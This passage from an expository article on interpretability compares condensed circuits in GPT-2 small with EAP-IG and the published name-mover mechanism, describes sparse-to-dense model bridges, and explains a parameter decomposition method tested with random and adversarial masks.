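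The third kind of evidence is that, typically, every edge of the condensed circuit was also in the larger circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model. In a random set of the same size, 8% of the edges would have been in that larger circuit. The adapter therefore did not move the behaviour to parts of the model that had looked irrelevant. But some overlap was bound to occur, because the loop uses EAP-IG and makes its first cuts before the adapter has learned anything. An edge can also stay in the circuit while the computation in the components it connects changes.

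Only the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small can be compared with a known mechanism. The condensed version has 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. An EAP-IG circuit with the same accuracy includes 25 of the 26 and 36 others. The condensed circuit keeps all three name movers but loses three of the eight backup name movers and both previous token heads, so Senthil Kumar describes it as a sufficient part of the published mechanism.

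To test whether the heads still did the jobs assigned to them, Senthil Kumar replaced the S-inhibition heads' signal with the one from another sentence, which should change the answer in a predictable way. The answer changed as predicted in 93.0% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the EAP-IG circuit and 64.5% in the unaltered GPT-2. The altered model fits the published account better than GPT-2 itself, from which researchers derived that account. This makes the condensed circuit easier to understand, but it also suggests that condensation removed other routes that the original model uses. Removing the condensed circuit's edges from the original model would test this more directly, by showing whether the other routes are enough on their own.

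Dense models may not use circuits similar to those in sparse models trained from scratch. The bracket-counting mistake that Gao and colleagues predicted also occurs in dense models, which suggests some similarity. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate each layer's activations from one model to the other. In one test, they changed one channel in the sparse model from its value for a double quotation mark to its value for a single quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. These results, which Gao and colleagues call preliminary, show that the dense model contains a signal matching the sparse model's, but they don't show that it computes the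 signal with a similarly small circuit.

### Parts that must be removable in any combination

Another way to meet the objection is to leave the model as it is and divide it into better parts. Researchers at the company Goodfire and elsewhere did this in Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method splits each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of simple matrices, each the product of two vectors:

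$$W = \Delta + \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Here $\Delta$ is what the simple parts don't reproduce, and training keeps it small. One part can span several attention heads or neurons. A second network estimates the causal importance $g_c$ of each part for each word of the input, from 0 if the model doesn't need the part there to 1 if the part is essential. Training pushes these values down so that the model needs as few parts as possible at each word.

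To test the estimates, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each part by a mask value $m_c$ and run the model with the resulting weights. The mask can take any value in the range

$$g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

An indispensable part always stays on, while an unneeded one can be on, off or anything in between. Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay nearly the same for every permitted setting, so any set of parts that includes the needed ones has to be enough to nearly reproduce the output. An ordinary keep-only test would check only the setting with all the unneeded parts off.

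In Niels and Iván's three-unit model, for example, unit $A$ passes the ordinary test by itself, but the stricter requirement counts all three units as needed, because removing only the −1 unit or only the +1 unit makes the answer wrong. The stricter requirement can therefore make circuits larger, as Hadad and colleagues' test did when it let every removed unit vary independently. However, the requirement doesn't reveal spare copies. If a feature is the maximum of $u_1$ and $u_2$, a researcher can call $u_1$ needed and $u_2$ unneeded, because every set that includes $u_1$ still works.

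There are too many settings to try them all, so the training uses a mix of random and adversarial masks. An optimiser adjusts the adversarial masks to do as much damage as the permitted range allows.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The result had about 10,000 parts in use and needed an average of 205 of them at each word, a compression ratio of about 49. The table gives the model's loss on new text, without $\Delta$, for several settings.

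| Parts left on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts | 2.72 |
| Random masks | 2.84 |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the increase from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it may look. Removing all the parts labelled unneeded at once therefore shows that they do contribute something.

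Adversarial masks are a much harder test. After 20 steps of optimisation, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and the model still produced partly sensible text. The divergence rose to 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320, compared with 67.2 when every weight matrix is zero. Masking some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts can therefore severely disrupt the output, so the decomposition doesn't fully meet its own requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such masks would not necessarily be desirable, so it remains unclear how robust a faithful decomposition should be.
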